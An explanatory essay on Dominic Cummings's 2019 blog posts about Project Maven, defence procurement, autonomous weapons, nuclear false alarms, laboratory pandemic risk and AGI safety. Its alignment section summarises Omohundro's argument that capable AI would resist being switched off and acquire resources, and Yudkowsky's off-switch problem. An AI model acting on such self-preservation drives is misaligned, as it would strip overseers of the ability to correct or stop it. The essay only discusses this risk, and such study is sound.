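# Dominic Cummings's 2019 blog posts on AGI safety, Project Maven and nuclear risk

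## Who Cummings was in 2019 and what he published

Dominic Cummings is a British political strategist. He directed Vote Leave, the winning campaign in the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, and in July 2019 he became chief adviser to the new prime minister, Boris Johnson. Earlier that year, while he held no government post, he wrote on his personal blog about artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. The main post, from 1 March 2019, is *On the referendum #31: Project Maven, procurement, lollapalooza results & nuclear/AGI safety* (Post #31 for short). In it he argued that governments are too badly run to handle technologies that can kill millions of people. He thought the most dangerous of these would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work.

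Cummings came to the subject from history and campaigning. According to a Wikipedia biography that Lowry (2020) reposted, he took a first in ancient and modern history at Oxford in 1994, then spent three years in Russia working for a group trying to start an airline in Samara. He later told the physicist Stephen Hsu, on Hsu's podcast *Manifold*, that the venture taught him the power of incentives, because the founders wanted a working airline while the local staff wanted to strip it and move the money abroad. He also blames bad incentives for most of what goes wrong in government.

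From 1999 to 2002 Cummings ran the campaign against British entry into the euro. He then spent eight months as director of strategy for the Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith. Between 2007 and January 2014 he advised Michael Gove, first in opposition and then at the Department for Education. He took over Vote Leave in October 2015. In March 2019, the month of Post #31, the Commons privileges committee recommended that the House admonish him for contempt for failing to appear before an inquiry into false news during the referendum. On 2 April MPs passed the resolution admonishing him.

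The blog had long connected technical writers with Westminster. Cummings told Hsu that he had read Hsu's blog since about 2004 and had forwarded Hsu's warnings about the American housing market to many people before the financial crisis. Post #31 also passes on technical writers' ideas, on a larger scale.

### The posts

Cummings's 2019 posts built on earlier ones. In January 2017 he wrote about systems management, his term for the methods American managers developed in the Manhattan Project, the missile programmes and Apollo for running very large technical projects. In 2018 he wrote about ARPA and Xerox PARC, the Pentagon research agency and the company laboratory behind much of the internet and the personal computer. His AI posts from around the same time were narrower. One discussed the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had argued that neural networks lack a model of cause and effect,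 and another collected links to AI papers.

Cummings published the bio-lab post on 4 March 2019, three days after Post #31, under a title that begins "The most secure bio-labs routinely make errors that could cause a global pandemic". Most of it is an excerpt from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on accidents in high-security laboratories, and Cummings explicitly tied it to what he had written the week before on nuclear and AGI safety. An edit in April 2020 added a reference to coronaviruses, as Downing Street confirmed to Manavis (*Dominic Cummings edited an old blog to add a reference to coronaviruses*, 2020).

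*On the referendum #33* followed in June 2019. Its introduction, which *Link High Performance Government Dominic Cummings* reproduces on the discussion forum LessWrong, is about software and rooms that could help ministers think. Cummings compared the ordinary cabinet rooms of summer 1914 and October 1962 with "Seeing Rooms", where decision-makers could use interactive models to explore a complex situation, such as a fast-moving nuclear crisis. One LessWrong reader, citing Post #31, concluded that the government's most important strategist was "a straight-up rationalist", meaning a member of the forum's intellectual circle, where worry about AGI was already common. The reading list in Post #31 supports this, since it includes several writers from that circle.

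### The argument of Post #31

Cummings states his central claim near the top: "the limiting factor on applying new technologies is not the technology but management". By management he means both the organisation of the work and the ideas about how to use a new tool. He begins with Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that first used modern image-recognition AI on drone video in a combat theatre. He admires it for getting round the Pentagon's bureaucracy.

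Cummings next turns to military history. He writes that everyone could see after the First World War that tanks were possible, yet for twenty years official planners in Britain and France failed to absorb what a few of their own thinkers had seen. German officers did better, partly because their army had to start again from nothing after 1918. Cummings admits that this is a crude summary of a complex history. He gives a similar account of American precision weapons in the 1970s. The Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov grasped that accurate long-range missiles, sensors and computers together amounted to a revolution in warfare. In some ways he thought it through more deeply than the Pentagon, where established interests felt threatened by it. Cummings says China has studied the episode closely.

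Cummings next discusses cheap drones, autonomous weapons (which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack) and nuclear weapons. He argues that bad management not only slows governments' adoption of useful technology but also leads them to guard dangerous technology carelessly, with insecure missile sites, false alarms and weak computer security. He expects AI to make crises in such a system faster and more confusing.

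He then turns to procurement, in the longest passage of the post that is mainly in his own words. He argues that the United States worked out how to run huge projects and then forgot. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, and the Pentagon afterwards pushed him out as too difficult. The people running the missile programme of the 1950s had to relearn his lessons and build a new organisation outside the normal structure. George Mueller brought those lessons to NASA for Apollo, but the agency went back to ordinary habits when he left after the moon landing. Britain, Cummings says, never learned them. He says the state spends about £250 billion a year on procurement and contracts under rules so slow and complex that they favour large, well-connected companies, and that officials who preside over failures still get promoted.

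Cummings offers China as a counter-example. The engineer Qian Xuesen, who trained in California and later led China's missile and space work, argued that planners could study a whole society as one system by combining expert judgement with data and large computer models. Party cadres still study this discipline, and Cummings thinks it plausible that China could surpass the Pentagon at management within fifteen years. The remaining sections cover recent AI results, the growth of compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system) and AGI safety. He closes with the hypothesis that reducing these risks will take new habits among powerful people, a new global institution and public pressure, all at roughly the same time.

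The two halves of the argument are hard to join, because a government that learned to build things quickly would also build dangerous things quickly. Cummings sees this, and remarks that it would be ironic if America and China left their civilian bureaucracies as they are and applied Groves's methods only to military AI. Good management is therefore not enough by itself. The organisation's purpose also matters a great deal, and Post #31 offers much less on that than on speed.

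Sam Freedman, another former adviser to Gove, attacks Cummings's choice of examples in *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong* (2022). He objects that Cummings's favourite successes all come from the American military or from one-party states, that they were long, technical and largely hidden from the public, and that none was a major social reform. "All" goes too far, because Apollo belonged to a civilian agency and PARC to a company, but the objection still has force. Groves and Mueller each had a single engineering goal and a date by which they would know whether they had reached it. The work of keeping missiles or viruses safe never ends, and success means that nothing happens. Post #31 contains no example of a government that used systems management to keep such things safe for decades.

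### Borrowed expertise

Much of Post #31 is quotation. In the Maven section, Cummings reproduces more than a thousand words from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and adds two short paragraphs of his own. He then quotes at length from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, from *Science* on Qian, from Pearl and from the AI company OpenAI, and includes screenshots of charts. Between the quotations he connects the material to other subjects, usually Whitehall or Brexit, though he says the post "is not directly about Brexit at all".

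Cummings calls himself "extremely non-expert but interested", says he cannot judge between competing experts, and asks readers for corrections. After summarising one analysis of computing costs, he writes "I can't comment on the technical aspects of this" and makes only a point about the history of the Manhattan Project. Most of the technical claims are therefore only as reliable as the people he quotes, and readers can check them.

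The commentary needs more careful reading. Cummings writes about the civil service from firsthand experience at the Department for Education, and with total confidence. He says of Whitehall's failures that "Nobody cares". Elsewhere he sometimes puts a guess beside a documented fact. For instance, he mentions a serious theft of secrets from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, and describes the unidentified hacker as "possibly/probably AI-enabled" without giving any argument for it.

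### AGI and the alignment problem

The AI systems of 2019 were narrow. A program that played Go better than any person could not book a train ticket. AGI would be able to learn and do any intellectual work that people do, presumably including research on better AI. Many people who worry about AGI expect this research ability to let it pass human level and keep improving.

The alignment problem is how to ensure that a system more capable than people pursues goals people would accept. Cummings introduces it by quoting the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who holds that rational systems have "universal drives towards self-protection, resource acquisition, replication and efficiency". The reasoning applies even if the system isn't hostile and its engineers gave it a harmless goal. If it is good at finding means to ends, it has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, because it couldn't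 then reach its goal. It also has a reason to acquire money, electricity and computing power, because they would help with almost any goal. Unless its designers build in safeguards against these tendencies, a capable system could come into conflict with people over things that neither side was originally concerned with.

This argument applies only to systems that pursue goals consistently. Omohundro expects such systems because he thinks military and economic pressure will push designers to build them. Cummings quotes Omohundro's conclusion twice as an epigraph, but the premise appears only in the abstract of Omohundro's paper, in the reading list at the end, and Cummings does not argue for it.

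To show why the problem is hard, Cummings quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on it, about something as simple as an off switch. The machine has to want the switch to exist, let people press it, not press it itself, and keep these preferences if it rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky adds that when a machine is smarter than its makers, "you have to get it right on the first try". Engineers normally learn from failures, but here the first serious one might leave nobody able to make repairs. Cummings also quotes Russell on the hope that people and robots will simply work as a team. Russell argues that a robot cannot form a team with people unless it shares their objectives. Cummings himself wonders whether alignment may prove harder than AGI, so that only an AGI could solve it.

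### Downing Street and the data science team

Johnson appointed Cummings on 24 July 2019, less than five months after Post #31. In his 2023 newsletter *Snippets 10*, Cummings recalls arriving at No 10 wearing a T-shirt from a visit to OpenAI to prompt some thought about politics and technology. He found that the prime minister's office had no cloud computing service and, in his words, "worse tools than the average undergraduate".

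After the Conservatives won the December election, he advertised for help on his blog. In *'Two hands are a lot'*, posted on 2 January, Cummings (2020) called for data scientists, project managers, policy experts and "super-talented weirdos", a phrase Solomons picked out in *Inside the Cummings Revolution*. Cummings said he hoped to make his own role largely redundant within a year. One recruit, Andrew Sabisky, resigned in February after complaints about views he had expressed earlier.

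Cummings dates the start of the data science team to that January, while the team, 10 Data Science or 10DS, gives mid-2020 on its website. Both dates could be right if he began gathering people in January and the unit was formally set up later. *No. 10 to Beef Up Cummings's Data Unit* (2021), on the political blog Guido Fawkes, reported that he began looking for a £135,000-a-year head for the unit in July 2020, which supports this explanation. His plan had four parts: data engineering, data science, a "skunkworks" (a small group working outside normal procedures) and a unit for deep analysis.

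The Institute for Government, a London think tank, argued in *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves* that departments' data was of poor quality, full of gaps and locked in old computer systems, and that a small team at the centre could improve only a little of it. This diagnosis is close to Cummings's own view that the obstacle lies in the institutions around the technology.

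He left at the end of 2020, but the team continued, and No 10 was advertising two more posts in it the following February. In *Snippets 10*, Cummings says that Johnson marginalised the team and that Liz Truss moved it out of the prime minister's office on her first day, in September 2022. Guido Fawkes' *Rishi Sets About Dismantling Liz's No. 10 Reforms* (2022) also lists data science among the units that left No 10 under Truss, and adds that it stayed out when Rishi Sunak reversed many of her other changes. Cummings is the only source for the claim that the move happened on her first day.

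His other account is that Keir Starmer, prime minister from July 2024, signed the team's closure. Evidence from Starmer's early period in office suggests otherwise. In a UK Parliament written answer, *10 Downing Street* (2024), the Cabinet Office minister Georgia Gould told MPs that September that the team had 21 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of July, against a standing headcount of 25, and a budget of £2.347 million for the year. In a companion answer, she described its work as building predictive models, advising on evidence and tracking the delivery of government priorities. Later, when Morgan McSweeney was Starmer's chief of staff, Rachel Sylvester reported that 20 outside technology experts were about to join 10DS, with the first starting that week. If Starmer did close the team, he did so after his office had begun to expand it.

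## Project Maven, autonomous weapons and DeepMind

Cummings took his account of Project Maven from Allen (2017), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. American drones were filming far more than anyone could watch. A team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of one drone's footage, and most of the rest disappeared unseen. In April 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, set up a new team to use image-recognition software for the dullest part of the job, counting cars and people on a screen. None of the new team's six founding members was an expert in AI.

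The Pentagon normally buys technology in consecutive stages, with one organisation defining the requirements, another developing the technology and a third putting it into service. Maven's staff ran these stages at the same time. While people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the software, engineers built computing clusters and trained early versions, and drone analysts tested these and reported problems to the developers. The first algorithms reached analysts working against Islamic State in early December, about six months after the funding arrived. The project cost about $70 million. Allen credited its success to a small team that could bring in outside partners and test its work with users from the start.

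Cummings concludes that the Pentagon found its own bureaucracy harder to overcome than the enemy. A single, very new project is thin evidence for that. Allen wrote his article in the month the algorithms went into service, so he could report praise from users but not whether the software made any difference to the war. Cummings reproduced the article fifteen months later without adding newer results. According to IBTimes UK, the early software sometimes misidentified objects and analysts had to correct it. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, said that it was used over places that differed from those it had trained on.

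Cummings cut a passage from the article saying that AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow, data-rich problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Without it, readers of Post #31 cannot see that Maven was quick partly because its task was forgiving. Allen also wrote that AI was ready to transform many missions "even if the department is not yet ready" for the organisational, ethical and strategic consequences, but Cummings's quotation stops before "even if". Cummings did keep Allen's warning that drone footage could help to decide whom to attack.

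He also left out a sentence about technology companies' reluctance to work with the national security agencies. Maven had already lost a partner to that reluctance by March 2019. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. Post #31 never mentions the withdrawal. This omission weakens his management lesson, because a team that gets its talent from private companies depends on engineers who can refuse to take part. Cummings could answer that the data company Palantir soon took Google's place and the work continued.

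### Tanks, precision weapons and Apollo

Cummings's best reply to the complaint that he relies on a single example is that Maven repeats an old pattern. His first case is the tank. He argues that generals such as Guderian and Manstein saw that moving much faster could bring a disproportionate advantage, and the German plan of 1940 proved them right. Yet he also says that the Nazi regime made very similar errors about air power, particularly long-range bombers. So by his own account, Germany's fresh start after 1918 led to good thinking about tanks but poor thinking about air power.

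Precision-strike weapons are a harder case for Cummings, who uses their history to show that ideas matter more than hardware. American engineers of the 1970s hoped that these weapons would find and destroy distant targets almost automatically, and a Pentagon office under Andrew Marshall studied what the Soviet marshal Ogarkov wrote about them. The Soviet Union had the better theorist and the KGB stole much of the technology, but Soviet industry still could not keep up. The United States, despite its obstructive officials, used some of these weapons in the Gulf War of 1991. In a passage that Cummings quotes, Allen credits stealth and precision weapons with giving America a near-monopoly on victory in non-nuclear war for almost four decades.

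The better defence of Cummings here is that stealth aircraft came from Lockheed's Skunk Works, a secret unit working outside the usual procedures, so the Pentagon succeeded where it bypassed its own system. Calling the Soviet failure a failure of management is a weaker defence, because it defines "management" so broadly that the word covers nearly anything a state can get wrong.

Cummings says the same of Apollo. He cites George Mueller's remark, late in life, that modern procurement law would make the moon programme impossible unless the government ran it in secret. He blames Robert McNamara's Pentagon staff, who in the 1960s replaced the methods of Groves and Mueller with procedures meant to be more efficient but which led to overruns. He concedes that most large commercial projects also run late and over budget, and that this has barely improved in decades. If private companies fail in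 the same way, the incentives of politicians and civil servants can explain only part of the problem.

Freedman objects that Cummings's model cases come from the American military or one-party states. This objection is weaker here than against Cummings's plans for Whitehall, since Maven is itself a military project. Freedman's stronger objection is that the rules that slow down able people also restrain incompetent and dishonest ones. He recalls that at the Department for Education, Cummings wanted to lift almost all regulation from academies, the state schools that run outside local authority control. One school leader replied that a country with enough brilliant head teachers to make this work would not need the reforms.

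Cummings's answer on procurement is that the existing rules already let the wrong people through, because they favour companies like Carillion, the large outsourcing firm that collapsed in 2018. This is a good argument for simpler rules, but it gives no reason to think that a department would be safe with no rules at all.

### Would an arms race fix procurement?

Based on these cases, Cummings predicts that fear of what a rival is doing may lead governments to create military and intelligence organisations that escape the normal constraints. AI would then spread quickly through the armed forces while civilian government stayed as it was.

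On the military side he was partly right. Maven moved fast, but the Pentagon otherwise changed rather little. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven's main software a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The department then asked for $2.3 billion for it and a companion system. But CSIS also cites a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional spending watchdog, on the wider command network that Maven is meant to serve. The watchdog found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and that the services were duplicating one another's efforts.

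Cummings had a chance to test the civilian half himself during the pandemic, when he was one of the people running the government. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020) draws on 17 interviews with contractors, former officials and members of his team. In March 2020 he brought 22 technology companies to Downing Street to discuss the pandemic, but the government hired management consultants to plan its testing and tracing. That autumn the tracing service temporarily lost more than 10,000 cases because it was using Excel spreadsheets, a weakness that No 10 had heard about months earlier. Several technologists refused to help, some because the government was delivering Brexit. As Cummings would have predicted, a frightening emergency did not by itself fix civilian government.

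### Cheap drones and Russell's warning

Cummings also worries about small states and terrorist groups joining the arms race. In Post #31, he expects them to benefit from the smartphone industry, which has made sensors and processors so cheap that drone makers no longer depend on military budgets. Autonomy would make the drones harder to jam.

On autonomous weapons, Cummings relies on Stuart Russell, who describes a quadcopter an inch across, carrying one or two grams of explosive shaped to punch through a skull. About three million would fit in a lorry trailer, so three lorries could bring roughly ten million to New York. Even if only 5 or 10% found a target, there would be 500,000 to a million hits. Killing on that scale normally takes an army, but three people could program and launch this attack. Russell says every component is already on sale in some form, and that physical limits such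 as range and payload will constrain these weapons more than any weakness in their AI.

Evidence from recent wars contradicts the last claim, at least for now. Air Force Times interviewed Ukrainian drone companies in March 2026, and all said they leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs one of them, said automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. These figures are old for AI, and CSIS judges that the system has improved a great deal since.

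A few manufacturers' descriptions of their own practice suggest that the semi-autonomous drones in this war are mostly not autonomous weapons in the strict sense, though these descriptions can't establish how every army uses drones. A person still approves each attack, which the companies want to change. Matviyuk supports gradually reducing the operator's role, and thinks automatic targeting already works in large offensives where the targets are in the open.

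None of this answers Russell's New York example. Someone who wants to kill a crowd can use a weapon that is wrong 40% of the time, even though an army that wants to spare civilians cannot, and the people in a city street are not camouflaged. Russell allows for a failure rate of 90% or more. Post #31 does not address the harder questions of whether anyone could make millions of such devices unnoticed and how far something an inch wide can fly.

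### China's planners and the sale of DeepMind

Cummings thinks China is better placed for this contest because its officials study the methods that America forgot. He quotes a *Science* article reporting that systems engineers have helped with dams and the social credit system, a scheme for tracking the conduct of citizens and companies. In 2013 Xi Jinping described reform as a systems engineering problem.

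All this shows that China takes the subject seriously, but not that its ministries work better as a result. One of the scientists in the article, Gu Jifa, says that hard systems engineering worked for rockets but not for more complex social problems, so he and a colleague had to add the study of human relationships. The colleague warns that Chinese systems science has a long scientific leg and a short democratic one. Cummings quotes both men but does not consider what Gu's remark means for his hope of bringing Apollo's methods into government.

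In *Beware Dominic Cummings's technology investment arms race*, Chu compares this admiration with American alarm after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The columnist Walter Lippmann feared that the West was falling behind, although political control was already ruining Soviet science. Chu suspects that China's progress in AI is similarly exaggerated, and calls its efforts in semiconductors and electric cars disappointing. The judgement on cars now looks wrong, as China makes more electric cars than any other country. Cummings had anticipated the comparison, arguing that China, unlike the Soviet Union, can compete in chips and consumer electronics and already leads in some areas.

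The two also disagree over DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Cummings complains that Britain let it go for "trivial money" because nobody powerful in Whitehall understood what it was. Chu replies, correctly, that the sale had nothing to do with the European Union, but Cummings blames Whitehall for it. Chu's stronger point is that Germany, an EU member state, was planning powers to stop non-EU companies from taking stakes of 10% or more in German AI firms. Britain did not have to leave the EU to protect a company like DeepMind.

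Cummings's charge of ignorance is plausible but hard to check, because he names no official and does not say what ministers knew in 2014. He also does not say what they should have done. Keeping DeepMind British would have meant finding someone else to pay for its research, and Cummings describes in Post #31 how fast the cost of large AI experiments was rising. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 now lets ministers block purchases like that of DeepMind, and requires buyers to notify the government of many deals involving AI companies.

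### Maven grows up

Under Palantir, Maven grew from a tool for counting cars into a system for planning attacks. Allen co-wrote CSIS's account of it nine years after the team's founding. The software, Maven Smart System, puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on a single map and draws a yellow box around possible targets. An operator can choose one, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. It reportedly had over 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, which would mean about 80,000 by May 2026.

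Cummings therefore chose well in picking out a small programme that went on to change how the American military fights. The problem with suppliers also returned. From late 2024 Maven used Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, to search documents and help analyse targets. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared it a supply chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had depended on one AI vendor and could not easily switch. By June the department had also turned to Grok. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that a government legal brief described the model's use in Maven.

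The war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest test. The system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS thinks was possible before Maven existed. The White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000 (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

Nearly nine months later, the United States had not won, and Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The American commander had reportedly warned in July that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with winning. Cummings could fairly claim this as support, since Post #31 opens with Colonel John Boyd's motto, "People,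 ideas, machines – in that order!" But the post also calls speed crucial to success in conflict, and when it praised Maven, the project had shown little except that it could be deployed quickly.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 civilians dead, 120 of them children, and the monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible, but as of June the government had not officially admitted harming civilians.

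The Minab school stood on land that was once part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting on an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had appeared years earlier, and at least some analysts had noticed, but nobody entered the change in the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, likewise describes a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not communicate.

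Journalists and officials disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike on the school. In March, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cited former officers and others familiar with the campaign, who said the site had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer comparison of satellite images, or just a web search, could have revealed the school. Later reports give AI a larger role. Officials who knew the inquiry's findings told Bloomberg that rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI had contributed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes that investigators found. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human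 Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It also reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

These accounts are mostly compatible. People left a wrong entry in a database, and a system built for speed may then have passed it to reviewers who had little time to question it. How much the speed mattered will remain uncertain until the Pentagon publishes its findings, which it had not done by 26 November.

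The Minab strike is also relevant to the argument about rules. Cummings writes that bureaucracies slow things down "for some good but mostly bad reasons", and checking whether a building has become a school is a good reason. Air Force Times reports that in February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians by about 90% and reduced the casualty assessment team at Central Command, which ran the war, from ten people to one. Nobody has shown that these cuts caused the strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools that help to prevent such harm, and so do not get them. By September, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and begun to use AI more widely to verify its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

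## Nuclear accidents, laboratory errors and the edit of 2020

At Minab, bad information probably reached people who had little time to question it. Cummings's nuclear argument in Post #31 concerns the same combination, but with weapons that could kill millions. He points to insecure missile sites, weak computer security, false alarms, and the missiles that the United States and Russia keep ready to launch before they can confirm an attack. He asks why anyone would think powerful people are managing anything else well if they don't take this seriously. Most of his evidence is sound, but his brief account leaves out important details.

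One of Cummings's examples is a plane accidentally loaded with nuclear weapons and left unattended. This matches an incident in August 2007, when crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly fitted six nuclear-armed cruise missiles to a B-52 bomber. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before the Air Force realised the warheads were missing from storage. Cummings names no incident at a missile silo. The best-known break-in of those years took place at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores weapons-grade uranium. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the storage building.

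Cummings quotes a 2013 warning from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, that a cyberattack could make commanders lose trust in their information and in their ability to control American forces. He added the words "including nuclear" to the quotation in square brackets. The board did discuss nuclear weapons, but its complaint was that nobody had tested most of the systems from end to end against a highly skilled attacker. That is a serious gap, but it doesn't show that a hacker could disable or launch the missiles.

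### False alarms and launch on warning

The bear story in Post #31 is based on a real incident, which Scott Sagan describes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American nuclear accidents. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear. He set off the sabotage alarm, which was installed to protect the base, but faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned it into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

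Cummings also describes a US National Security Adviser sitting on his bed beside his sleeping wife, sure that she would never wake. The adviser was Zbigniew Brzezinski, who served President Carter. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, a military aide called Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Someone had fed data from a military exercise into the live computers. Historians disagree about whether this happened in November 1979 or during another false alarm in June 1980.

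Cummings thinks the world has survived such episodes by luck. That fits the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, when satellites reported five American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the warning was false before he could be certain. Luck explains Brzezinski's case less well, because staff found the mistake by comparing one set of sensors with another, as they were supposed to. Cummings doesn't consider how many of the near-misses ended because a safeguard worked. He notes that many incidents remain secret, so the public record may understate the problem.

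Cummings is least accurate about launch on warning, the policy of firing when sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. He says that American and Russian weapons "remain on" it, "i.e. a hair trigger". The United States keeps about 400 land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes, but the president has to order any launch, and could wait because the missile submarines would survive to retaliate. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to keep the option of launching under attack but rely on it less. Russia's published policy of 2020 lists reliable data on an incoming missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. So "hair trigger" is an exaggeration, at least for the United States. But a president considering a launch under attack might have only about ten minutes to decide, and Cummings is right that a false alarm would be most dangerous then.

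He adds that politicians drew the wrong lesson from the end of the Cold War, and cites two books by Keith Payne, an American strategist who worked on nuclear policy in George W. Bush's Pentagon. Payne argues that leaders differ in what they value, what they know and how much risk they will accept, so a threat that stops one may not stop another. Deterrence theorists, he says, assumed any opponent would weigh a nuclear threat much as they would themselves. Forty years without a nuclear war can't prove the theory right, because leaders may have held back for other reasons. Cummings adopts this criticism but doesn't mention Payne's remedies, which include missile defences and a wider choice of nuclear options. Many arms controllers think those would make a rival more nervous and quicker to fire.

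### AI in a nuclear crisis

Cummings predicts in a single sentence of post #31 that AI will make such crises faster and more confusing, and readers must infer the reasons from his earlier passage on precision weapons. He expects AI to speed up long-range strikes with conventional weapons whose effects come close to those of nuclear ones. Meanwhile, hackers would attack the networks that commanders depend on, and propaganda would change what the public believes is happening. A leader who saw missiles heading for radar stations or command posts might then have to guess within minutes, without reliable data, whether a nuclear attack had begun.

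AI could also make warnings more reliable. Software can compare satellite and radar data in seconds, and might learn to recognise the kind of reflected sunlight that caused the Soviet false alarm in 1983. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and that people would keep control of them. Cummings's later proposal for Seeing Rooms shows some sympathy with this view.

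Nobody has real nuclear attacks to train such software on, only tests and simulations. Maven's early software struggled in places unlike those it had trained on, and false alarms usually have causes the designers did not foresee. AI makes a crisis safer if leaders use the time it saves to check the warning again. In Iran, however, American commanders used Maven's speed to hit more targets, which suggests that armed forces may not use the extra time for checking.

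In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision itself. The three-country promise is wider, since "informing" covers the warning and analysis that come before an order. A promise about the final decision alone does little for a president who has ten minutes to decide using data sorted by machines. Neither promise includes a means of verification.

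After leaving government, Cummings made similar charges against Britain, calling its nuclear weapons infrastructure a scandal with enormous classified costs. The National Audit Office found in January 2020 that three building projects at British nuclear sites were £1.35 billion over budget and up to six years late. This supports his complaint about money, but outsiders can't check his claims about secret problems.

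### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

Cummings writes in Post #31 that the nuclear record "matches" new research on high-security laboratories, which he then excerpted in the bio-lab post. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) is the source of that research and covers laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two highest. Klotz was most worried about H5N1 bird flu viruses that scientists had altered to spread through the air between mammals. At least 14 laboratories were doing this work.

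Klotz collected two sets of American accident reports. The first came from the programme that regulates the most dangerous pathogens and contained 749 incidents between 2009 and 2015, 79% of which Klotz attributed to human error. The second came from the National Institutes of Health and contained 128 incidents, 67% of them due to human error. Many incidents were mundane, such as when a researcher closed a centrifuge lid on a stray wrench, which jumped and knocked a plate of samples onto the bench. Klotz concluded that better buildings and machinery would not prevent releases, because so many accidents start with a needle, a spill or a missed step.

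These percentages show what causes accidents, but not how often a virus gets out. To estimate that, Klotz used an earlier estimate of a 20% chance that at least one of ten laboratories working on such a flu would release it into the community over ten years. That is about one release for every 450 years of a single laboratory's work. Klotz then put the chance that a release would start a pandemic at about 15%, by averaging the results of two very different models. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 3% chance of a pandemic per decade from those ten laboratories.

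Klotz adds that National Institutes of Health reports imply a release probability five to ten times higher. This multiplier can't apply to the 20% itself, since ten times 20% is 200%. If it applies to the yearly rate, the chance of at least one release in the decade rises to 67–89%, and the chance of a pandemic to 15–28%. The higher figures rest on a small number of infections, some of them with tuberculosis. All the estimates assume that people handling a potential pandemic virus make mistakes about as often as people handling less dangerous ones. Klotz also says that nobody knows how deadly or contagious the altered viruses would be in humans. But Klotz's case doesn't need the higher figures, because even 3% per decade is a lot to risk for one narrow line of research.

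Cummings makes a broader claim than Klotz. The title of his post says that the most secure laboratories "routinely make errors that could cause a global pandemic", but most errors in Klotz's data involved pathogens that could not cause one. The National Institutes of Health reports included no incidents from level 4 laboratories, although Klotz thinks this reflects the reporting rules. Klotz ends by stressing that the warning covers "only a very small subset of pathogen research" and that most of the rest should go ahead without unnecessary regulation. The excerpt in the bio-lab post, as Lowry reproduces it, stops just before that passage.

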